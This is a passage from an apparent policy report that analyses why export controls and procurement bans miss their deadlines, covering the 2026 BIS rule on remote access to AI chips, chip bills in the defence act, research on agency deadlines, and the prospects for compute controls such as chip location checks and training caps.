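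The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap. The bureau released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau considers applications case by case.

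Under American export rules, an exporter also "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat.

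#### What counts as significant

The licence requirement applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several working as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, and real training runs are slower.

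The threshold will get weaker if BIS doesn't change it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a year later the same 750 chips could match that model in less than nine months. If the fall is only threefold, they would take about 17 months. A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

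Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most of the chips that Chinese companies were renting when the rule began therefore remain available to them for three months. BIS planned this short delay, but it covers the part of the rule that matters most at the start.

#### Why it came when it did

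The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on shipping chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an odd thing for a Commerce Department agency to announce about its own regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms.

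Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a few days before the rule came out, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. The scandal probably decided when the rule came out but had less influence on what it contained, because officials don't write 132 pages of regulation in a few days.

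Critics called the rule late or unclear. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, called the new limits welcome and overdue, but thought Beijing might retaliate. Morrison Foerster said BIS had made disputable claims about whether data centres had broken the law by serving Chinese customers before the rule existed. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule began.

### Three chip bills in the defence act

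By 9 December 2026, Congress was close to putting some of these controls into law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The bill's text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December.

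- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips go, to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict exports of equipment for making chips, which mostly affects ASML.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips and give Congress more power to review exports of advanced chips, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

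#### What an 18-month ban would add

Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, the best chip that Washington allows into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A congressional ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would therefore change few shipments at first. Its main effect would be to stop the administration from reversing its policy, as it did with the H20 and the H200. BIS can't suspend an act of Congress by publishing a notice, although Congress could include a waiver in the act, as it often does.

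If the president signed the bill in December, the 18 months would end in about June 2028, when Blackwell chips will have been on the market for more than three years. Chinese companies could first get licences for the H200 around two years after Nvidia launched it, so supporters could fairly say the ban would produce a longer delay than the licensing system usually has. But unless Congress voted again to extend the ban, the decision would go back to BIS.

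#### The lobbying

In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China.

Nvidia lobbied again in September 2026, when it and AMD pressed the White House to remove or soften the Overwatch Act, which Congress had added to the defence bill in July (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of putting its profits ahead of national security. Beijing also opposed the bills, calling US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

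This time the lobbying hadn't worked by early December. Huang had returned as chief executive in late November after Trump vouched for him, and lawmakers in both parties responded by asking for tighter limits, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). In the first week of December Huang faced tough questions at a Senate hearing. Just before it, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills the last approval they needed. The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang had pushed lawmakers to back the package. The bills had been in development for months, so the scandal wasn't the only cause, but without it Nvidia's lobbying might well have succeeded again.

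### How these slips differ from those of the sourcing bans

Six of the seven controls below took effect on the promised date or earlier.

| Control | Date promised | Date it bound | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | 21 October 2022 | Same day | Waivers for the H200 from 2026 |
| Tighter test for chips | November 2023 | October 2023 for Nvidia's data centre chips | None at the start |
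| Checks by chip factories | 31 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 May 2025 | Never | Withdrawal |
| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | Same month | Waivers after about three months |
| Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | Same day | Suspension after 42 days, until at least 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access | 19 November 2026 | Same day, but 17 February 2027 for existing customers | None so far |

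The bans on circuit boards and Huawei equipment slipped because the Pentagon had no rule in place, or because operators lacked money or replacement radios. BIS had its text ready each time, and exporters could comply by not shipping. Three of its controls failed because the administration decided it no longer wanted them in that form. A contractor can often see a sourcing ban's delay coming by checking whether the agency has published a proposal. That check would not have warned exporters about the AI Diffusion Rule, which had a complete text and a firm date in April 2025.

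Controls on AI chips have a record of starting on time partly because BIS normally announces a control when the rule is finished and sets the date itself, so it has little opportunity to be late. Congress sets dates for sourcing bans years ahead, before anyone has written the rule. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips for four years before BIS required licences for it, but that wait doesn't count as a slip because nobody had promised an earlier date. A better comparison would measure from when the government first recognised a problem, and BIS would look much slower.

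BIS can suspend controls as quickly as it imposes them, because the law exempts both kinds of notice from the usual rulemaking steps. It filed its latest suspension of the Affiliates Rule four days before the suspension was needed. The Pentagon couldn't suspend Section 889 this way because only Congress could change the date, so it had to settle for a partial waiver.

The three controls that failed did so within about four months. The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, allowed H20 sales again after about three months and suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. The three older controls that lasted more than four months were still in force in December 2026, although BIS had loosened the first two for the H200. The remote access rule was then only three weeks old.

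That pattern is suggestive, but seven controls are a small sample. All three failures happened within about six months in 2025, under one administration, so they may reflect that year's politics more than a general tendency of new controls. If the pattern holds, the remote access rule is in its riskiest period until about March 2027. The Affiliates Rule comes up for decision again on 10 January, five weeks before the grace period for existing data centres ends.

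## How to find the cause of a delay

The magnet ban and the Affiliates Rule have each slipped by a year or more. More mines and refineries outside China would probably have kept the magnet ban on schedule, but they would not have prevented the Affiliates Rule's delay, because the administration suspended that rule as part of a trade deal. A forecaster therefore needs to know why a restriction slipped as well as by how much.

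Seven causes cover the cases so far. For each cause, the table gives a question to ask and the documents most likely to contain the answer. The Unified Agenda is the government's regularly updated list of rules that agencies are working on.

| Question | Where to look | Usual form of slip |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone take out equipment they already own? | Verbs in the law, extension requests for single sites | Short postponements, one applicant at a time |
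| Can buyers tell whether they have the restricted goods? | Comments on the proposed rule | Waivers for low-risk goods, carve-outs for components |
| Could other suppliers fill the orders by the date? | Capacity figures, delivery times, factory opening dates | Postponement of the ban or its hardest stage |
| Has the government promised money it doesn't have? | Appropriations, set against approved costs | Postponement until the money arrives |
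| Will buyers have a text to apply on the date? | Federal Register, Unified Agenda, lists of open cases | Missing rule, or a late memo with a narrower scope |
| Do a few firms bear most of the cost? | Lobbying disclosures, letters to committees, drafts of the bill | Carve-out or withdrawal |
| Could leaders get something for giving it up? | Trade announcements, matching steps by another government | Suspension, or waivers by licence |

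The practical questions come before the political ones because a company that dislikes a ban will usually tell officials that it can't comply in time, and they can't easily tell from its letter whether that is true. Someone who has already checked the equipment, the suppliers and the money can judge the claim.

### Equipment, suppliers and money

When a deadline slips because installed equipment takes time to replace, the extension requests cite towers, permits and crews. The reasons change from one request to the next while the remaining work shrinks, as happened with the rural operators replacing Huawei radios. Buyers should have stopped ordering the restricted equipment by then, so if they are still placing new orders, the installed equipment can't fully explain the delay.

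Buyers ask for more time both when they can't see into their own supply chain and when they have no substitute available. A buyer without a substitute can name the part, its maker and the delivery time for the alternative, while one that can't see into its supply chain describes how hard the search would be, as the Pentagon did with its example of a camera in a parking lot. The agency's own estimates can confirm that the supply chain is hard to trace, as the FAR Council's did for Section 889. In these cases, officials tend to exempt whole categories of goods because they can't list the firms that need help.

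If the suspected cause is a missing substitute, it helps to ask whether more money would bring the goods sooner. Domestic producers are a useful source because they want the ban and so have a reason to publish their capacity, though also to exaggerate it. A factory's record, such as reaching full production two years after opening, gives a better estimate of how long supply will take than either side's lobbying.

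Late funding is the easiest cause to test because the funding sometimes arrives, as it did for the smaller American telecom operators in 2025. Any delay that remains after that must have another cause. An analyst can test other causes the same way, by finding a time when one obstacle disappeared while the others remained and checking how much of the delay disappeared with it.

### How often agencies miss their deadlines

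Researchers have counted missed deadlines for rules far more carefully than for bans. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, built a dataset from agencies' reports in the Unified Agenda, in which about 8 percent of rulemakings had a deadline set by Congress. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites their article as showing that agencies finished on average 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant rules.

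Deadlines speed agencies up a little. In a letter to the White House budget office, Gersen and O'Connell compared the time from proposal to final rule for proposals made between 1995 and 2008. Routine rules took 311 days with a deadline and 395 without one. Significant rules took 487 days with a deadline and 508 without, a difference of only three weeks. If the rule on Chinese semiconductors took 487 days, the final version would appear in June 2027, six months before that ban starts. At that pace, a proposal on circuit boards published at New Year 2027 would become final around May 2028.

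*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) used the same source for 1995 to 2014. It collected about 4,320 deadlines and kept the 2,684 with usable records. Agencies met 47.4 percent of them. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security met between 39 and 41 percent. The method favoured the agencies, since it counted an interim rule as success and resolved unclear dates in their favour. The true rate could be lower still if agencies keep worse records of the deadlines they miss.

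An agency's measured record also depends heavily on which deadlines are counted. Atherley found that the Environmental Protection Agency met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, the highest rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines. But Wu cites a 2005 GAO audit which found that the agency had missed 256 of 338 Clean Air Act deadlines.

The closest match to sourcing bans comes from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2019), which examined how the Pentagon carried out the purchasing provisions of the defence acts for fiscal 2010 to 2018. Congress set deadlines for 32 rule changes or pieces of guidance, and the Pentagon met eight. All eight were fairly simple changes that didn't need public comment.

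That result is less surprising given how long each route takes. The Pentagon needed 506 days on average to issue a final rule, 322 for an interim rule and 187 for a class deviation, the kind of memo it used for Section 805. The longest of the 32 deadlines was 365 days. Sourcing bans usually allow more time, so one in four is probably too pessimistic a forecast for them. But time alone isn't enough, since the Pentagon had five years to carry out the circuit board ban and still missed the deadline.

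#### Rules that never come

Some rules never appear. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) traced 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 that let the Interior Department write rules. By 1990, 41 percent had produced at least one final rule. The figure was 63 percent for laws that required a rule instead of only allowing one. A deadline raised the estimated chance of a rule by 22 or 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but the evidence for this effect is weak because only 27 of the laws had a deadline.

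The same data also suggest checking whether the department has published a proposed rule. Half of the laws that led to a proposed rule did so within 19 months, and about 80 percent of the department's proposals became final. A two-year-old ban with no proposed rule is therefore in much more danger than one whose proposal has attracted hundreds of hostile comments. This evidence comes from a single department and is more than 35 years old, but the basic procedure hasn't changed.

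An advance notice, which only asks for ideas, is a much stronger sign of delay than a proposal. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first listing in the agenda. Those that began with an advance notice took more than four. Nobody knows whether the notice slows the work or whether agencies use it for the hardest rules. The circuit board rule began with an advance notice, and either explanation would make a delay more likely.

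#### Unable or unwilling

An agency can miss a deadline because it lacks the time and staff, or because it has them and chooses not to act. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* takes this distinction from the legal scholar Eric Biber and adds that courts may pay little attention to it. The distinction matters for a forecast because extra staff would help only the first kind of agency.

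Bertelli and Doherty's *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (2019) studied rules with deadlines from 1995 to 2012 and found that political feasibility and agency capacity both help to explain their timing. Atherley's yearly figures show the effect of capacity. Agencies met more than 70 percent of their deadlines in 2000 but less than 35 percent in 2011, although nearly the same number fell due (188 and 180). Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two huge laws on health insurance and financial regulation, so the difficulty of the rules probably mattered more than their number.

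When an agency is short of staff, the case still moves, with the draft going to the lawyers, then to the White House, and back. New laws can also send the case back to the start. According to GAO, Congress wanted a change to the rules on buying commercial goods within 180 days but got it after nearly 800, partly because the staff merged it with an earlier order from Congress. An unwilling agency leaves the case at the same stage and keeps postponing the forecast date. The final rule for Section 889 looks more like a case of unwillingness, since its forecast date was pushed back by three and a half years.

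Courts can push an unwilling agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people affected by a delay can sue, but only over an action the law requires. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of court-ordered deadlines. Most of those deadlines came from lawsuits over endangered species and pollution, which have determined plaintiffs. A late sourcing ban has few determined plaintiffs, because contractors benefit from the delay and Congress can rarely sue an agency itself. American circuit board makers might sue, since they lose orders while the rule is late.

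Politics can also weaken a deadline before anyone sues. *A Race for the Regs* argues that deadlines spur agencies more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. If so, a ban passed by one party and carried out by the other's officials is less likely to meet its deadline.

### Firms with a lot to lose

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. Sourcing bans often fit this pattern because a few vendors would pay for the change, while hardly anyone will lobby for the benefit, a somewhat safer government.

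Lobbyists leave good records because they have to tell legislators exactly what to change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asked the armed services committees to drop a section limiting share buybacks and dividends at Pentagon contractors, warning that the limits could force companies to leave defence work. Opponents of a sourcing ban can also make this threat, which is hard to check before the deadline.

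A firm's request is some evidence of its motive. Asking for a fixed period, with a plan for using it, suggests a practical obstacle, while asking to delete the section suggests that the firm objects to the cost. The final text is better evidence. Officials probably wrote a carve-out for security reasons if it follows a difference in risk, as Section 889's exemption for equipment that can't read data does, but probably not if it matches the product lines of the firms that lobbied. The German contracts are hard to classify this way, because antennas are less sensitive than the software that controls them and are also expensive to replace.

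Some bans do have organised supporters, such as the American board makers, whose filings let a forecaster check the vendors' claims.

### Promises that are best to make and best to break

A government can announce a restriction it sincerely wants and no longer want it when the deadline arrives. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains how this happens even if officials know all the relevant facts and their goals never change. People act on what they expect the government to do later, so a government that always makes the best choice for the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule.

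Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it says it won't pay for dams. But once enough people have built, its best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams.

A sourcing ban can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces a ban that starts in two years. Suppliers first decide whether to spend money finding new parts. When the ban is due to start, the government decides whether to enforce or waive it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

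| | Government enforces | Government waives |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers prepared | Government 10, suppliers −3 | Government 6, suppliers −3 |
| Suppliers did not prepare | Government −5, suppliers −8 | Government 0, suppliers 0 |

If the suppliers have prepared, the government gets 10 by enforcing the ban and 6 by waiving it, so it enforces. If they haven't, the government would lose 5 by enforcing the ban, because the army would be left without radios, and gets 0 by waiving it, so it waives. The suppliers can work this out in advance. They would lose 3 by preparing and nothing by waiting, so they wait, and the government gets 0. If they were certain that the government would enforce the ban, they would prepare, losing 3 instead of 8, and the government would get 10.

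The example only works if many suppliers are unprepared at once or an unprepared supplier is indispensable. A single replaceable supplier that waits will lose its contract. The danger is greatest where the government buys from very few firms, and those firms also find it easiest to lobby.

Trade bargaining follows the same logic. Suppose an export control is worth 4 to the country that imposes it, and a rival can retaliate with restrictions that harm the country by 6. If the country keeps its control after the rival retaliates, it ends up with 4 − 6 = −2. If both sides suspend their measures, it ends up with 0, so it suspends. A rival that expects this has a strong incentive to retaliate. If everyone knew that the country would not trade its control away, retaliation would gain the rival nothing, and the country would probably keep the benefit of 4.

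Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes the officials who decide later consider how expectations about their decision affected what people did earlier. This is true even if those officials consider the entire future. The problem doesn't require a bad ruler or a divided society either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it can arise even when all households are identical.

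When leaders have traded a restriction away, its documents differ from those for the other causes of delay. The rule's text is complete, and the companies it covers could obey it. The announcement of the suspension cites no new finding about the security risk, and another government takes a matching step at about the same time. The suspension often has an end date, which keeps the restriction available for the next round of talks. A new president who never wanted the restriction can produce some of the same signs, but that is a change of goals, not a commitment problem. The AI Diffusion Rule seems to be an example of such a change.

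### Slips that somebody may have planned

Legislators may also choose a date they know is too early so that firms start looking for new suppliers at once. Officials then give waivers to firms that tried and failed to find them. If that is the plan, an early date followed by waivers is a success, and it would be wrong to count it as a slip.

In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), as Wu recounts, the Supreme Court described a kind of deadline that "seeks speed" by binding officials without removing their power to act if they miss it. The Interior Department data suggest that a deadline makes an agency more likely to issue a rule, even if the rule is late.

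Other evidence points the other way. Wu notes that Congress may set deadlines too short for political reasons. The financial reform law of 2010 required more than 400 rules within a year, and agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. It is hard to believe that this shortfall was planned. Atherley notes that deadlines are also associated with poorer analysis, because agencies cut corners to meet them. And people stop preparing for a deadline that moves often enough. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which sets standards for driving licences. According to Sylvester's *Compelling Compliance* (2024), the newest enforcement date was May 2025, 17 years after the first.

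Four kinds of evidence would separate a planned slip from a failure:

- The original law contains the waiver power and an end date for it. In a failure, officials ask for the power shortly before the deadline.
- Applicants have to show a plan and some progress.
- Firms search their supply chains and order replacements between the passage of the law and its date.
- Waivers cover fewer firms each year and then end.

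The best evidence of why a deadline slipped is what firms did before it. Ideally, one would compare firms that expected a waiver with similar firms that didn't. Committee reports and testimony from before the law passed can also show what legislators intended. Statements made after the deadline are weak evidence, because officials who missed it have a reason to claim that the delay was intentional.

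The agency-head waivers in Section 889 best fit the view that the delay was planned, because the law set their end date and required a removal plan. The Pentagon's waiver for low-risk goods fits less well, because it didn't depend on any effort to comply. The telecom programme fits partly, because extensions required a plan, but a funding gap would not make operators move faster.

Reading a delay as planned doesn't fit the export controls at all, because a seller needs little preparation to stop shipping and the waivers for Nvidia's chips grew over time. That reading explains one part of one ban well, but it is a poor default for the rest.

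### The causes case by case

The table uses short labels for the seven causes: installed base, hidden supply chain, no substitute, late money, late rule, lobbying and traded away. Where no deadline has slipped yet, it lists the most likely cause of a future slip as a risk. "Confidence" is a judgment of how certain the main cause is.

| Case | Form of slip | Main cause | Also at work | Confidence |
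|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Pentagon's low-risk goods | Waiver | Hidden supply chain | Late rule | Medium |
| Section 889, extension to parents and affiliates | Missing rule | Late rule | None clear | High |
| Circuit boards, 2023 to 2027 | Postponement | No substitute | Hidden supply chain | Low |
| Circuit boards, from January 2027 | Missing rule | Late rule | Hidden supply chain | High |
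| Magnets, from the mine onwards | Postponement | No substitute | None clear | Medium |
| Section 805, listed companies | Carve-out | Late rule | Hidden supply chain | Medium |
| Chinese semiconductors | None yet | Risk: hidden supply chain | Late rule | Low |
| US telecom removal, first deadlines | Postponement | Late money | Installed base | High |
| US telecom removal, May 2026 onwards | Postponement | Installed base | No substitute | High |
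| UK, network core | Postponement | Installed base | No substitute | Medium |
| Germany, 2023 draft | Carve-out | Lobbying | Installed base | Medium |
| Canada, 5G | Missing rule | Late rule, since the bill died | None clear | High |
| European Union, 36-month limit | None yet | Risk: installed base | Lobbying | Low |
| H20 and H200 sales to China | Waiver | Traded away | Lobbying | Medium |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal | Lobbying | A new president's goals | Medium |
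| Affiliates Rule | Suspension | Traded away | None clear | High |
| Remote access to chips | None yet | Risk: traded away | Lobbying | Low |

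## How far the record applies to proposed compute controls

The seven causes of delay all come from rules about buying, removing or exporting hardware. Several proposals for controlling AI computing power would instead make chips report their location, put duties on developers who train very large models, require cloud companies to check their customers, or forbid training above a certain size. A forecast for one of these is of little use for the others, because a chip designer can probably add software to its own product within a year, while a treaty needs Washington and Beijing to agree.

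### Location checks and other limits built into chips

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The estimate is rough because it is based on the schemes that prosecutors and journalists uncovered. Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. BIS has very few resources for tracking chips through these sales, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

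A location check would confirm where a chip is after the sale. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. If a buyer registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur and then moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply. A slow network can make a chip look further away, but not closer. The chip also has to sign its answers with a secret key, since otherwise a smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to answer for it.

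The CSET researchers compared timed signals with four other methods: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software. Only timed signals and visits met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one timed signals caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, judged that designers could add the timing check fairly cheaply, through software alone.

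Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location alone doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The point about users is right, but it is a reason to add a rule about them, as BIS did in November 2026. The feasibility objection is weaker, because occasionally checking that a chip is still in the right region requires much less than real-time tracking.

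#### What the Chip Security Act would require, and when

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the House's defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. Its deadlines got longer while Congress was considering it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and compares it with the original. The last column assumes that Congress passes the bill in December 2026 and keeps the March deadlines.

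| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting chips that fail the check | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms in chips | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

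The work would fall mainly to chip designers, who would have to write the software and run the servers, and to BIS, whose staff would have to follow up each alarm. The designers know their own products, so a hidden supply chain is no obstacle. The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it doesn't require anyone to recall chips already abroad.

Lobbying is a more likely cause of delay. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, so his word alone would be weak evidence. His account does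 agree with CSET and IAPS, though, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) describes several checks that officials could introduce in about a year.

The other risk is that the rule comes late. The bill requires "robust consultation with the public" before the reporting rule, and a final rule within a year. BIS could therefore no longer skip public comments, a practice that has helped it keep to its dates.

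The dispute over feasibility may matter more after the bill passes than before. The March version calls only for techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, "to the maximum extent practicable", and lets the Commerce Department choose among methods that include inspections, timed signals and company attestations, which rest only on the company's word. A department short of time could accept attestations in December 2027 and truthfully say that the law had started on time. Section 889 began in much the same way, with a declaration that nobody checked.

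Other mechanisms would make the chip enforce a limit. A chip might need a new code from its manufacturer every few months to keep running, or be unable to work alongside more than a set number of others. These features need hardware that resists tampering by its owner, which engineers haven't finished developing. They would affect honest buyers as well as smugglers. A deadline for them would probably slip because, as with the circuit boards, there is no finished product to buy. Foreign customers who don't want a chip that Washington could switch off would help lobbyists seeking a delay.

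### Duties that start at a compute threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, along with the results of their safety tests. The department surveyed developers early the next year, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, ending a reporting duty that had started nearly on time and lasted about a year.

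The threshold itself reappeared in state law, and the European Union set a lower one.

| Law | Threshold | Start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 operations | Early 2024 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 10^25 | 2 August 2025 | In force, but older models have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | In force |
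| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | Three weeks from starting |

California's law shows why such duties tend to start on time. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. Complying takes them mostly staff time, and they had nothing to remove or replace.

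The European duties started on schedule even though the guidance was late. The AI Act called for a code of practice for developers by 2 May 2025, but the code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Contractors had similarly short notice under Part B of Section 889, whose rule came out 30 days before they had to comply. European developers had an easier time because the Commission couldn't fine them during the first year.

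New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect but kept the start date. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined the developers it covered by how much they spent on computing. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace that test with one based on $500 million in revenue and to lower the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed those changes in March, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new test is a carve-out because developers that spend heavily on computing but have less than $500 million in revenue escape the strictest duties. The law still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office that can write further rules. Developers will have to report to that office from the first day, so it needs at least a working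 way to receive reports by then.

The federal government is the bigger threat to the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order can't repeal a state's law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. Congress could go further, and a House draft from June would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national duties similar to the states' and add independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer,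 but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, the state laws might end while most of their duties remained in force. That would be a much smaller loss than in January 2025, when the federal duty ended and nothing replaced it.

None of these laws makes a developer cancel a training run, so their punctual start is weak evidence about a cap.

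### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, so a control on chips needs a way to find out who is renting. The usual proposal is to make cloud companies verify each customer's identity and owners, much as banks do, and report very large training runs to the government.

The United States has already missed a deadline for a control on computing power. In January 2021 President Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, two and a half years late. By then an order from President Biden had added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. The proposal still wasn't final in January 2025, four years after Trump's order. Officials had to decide which documents would prove identity, how to treat resellers abroad, and which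 training runs were large enough to report. Cloud companies, which would pay for the checks, warned that customers might move to foreign providers.

BIS has since reached many of the same customers through its remote access rule of November 2026. The rule doesn't require data centres to check anyone's identity, but Morrison Foerster points out that it applies even to chip holders who had no part in the original sale. Operators therefore have to find out who their customers' parent companies are and add up how much they rent to the Chinese ones.

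This rule took effect three days after BIS released it because BIS could use its existing power over exports, whereas the identity checks spent years in drafting.

The hidden supply chain becomes a problem again once a control takes effect. A Chinese company can rent computing power through a subsidiary in a third country or a reseller that never asks who the final user is, and the data centre can check only the customers it can see. A general duty to verify identity would help because it would also apply to resellers.

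### Caps on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and allow approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. Companies were already releasing models trained above the upper limit when MIRI drafted the treaty. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

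The treaty couldn't start until several things existed:

- The United States and China would have to agree, form a council to run the agreement and bring in nearly every other country.
- Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the AI chips already in use, partly by watching power consumption and supply chains.
- Owners would have to bring any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
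- Inspectors would need continuous access to those facilities, because ways of checking remotely what a chip is doing are still immature.
- Governments would have to restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the ban on large runs. A hidden group of 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need nearly two years at full speed to reach 10^24. But the low limit also means inspectors would have to deal with very many owners.

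The drafters admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up America's lead. They propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures. That would let the easy parts start on time, but the cap would then depend on every earlier stage.

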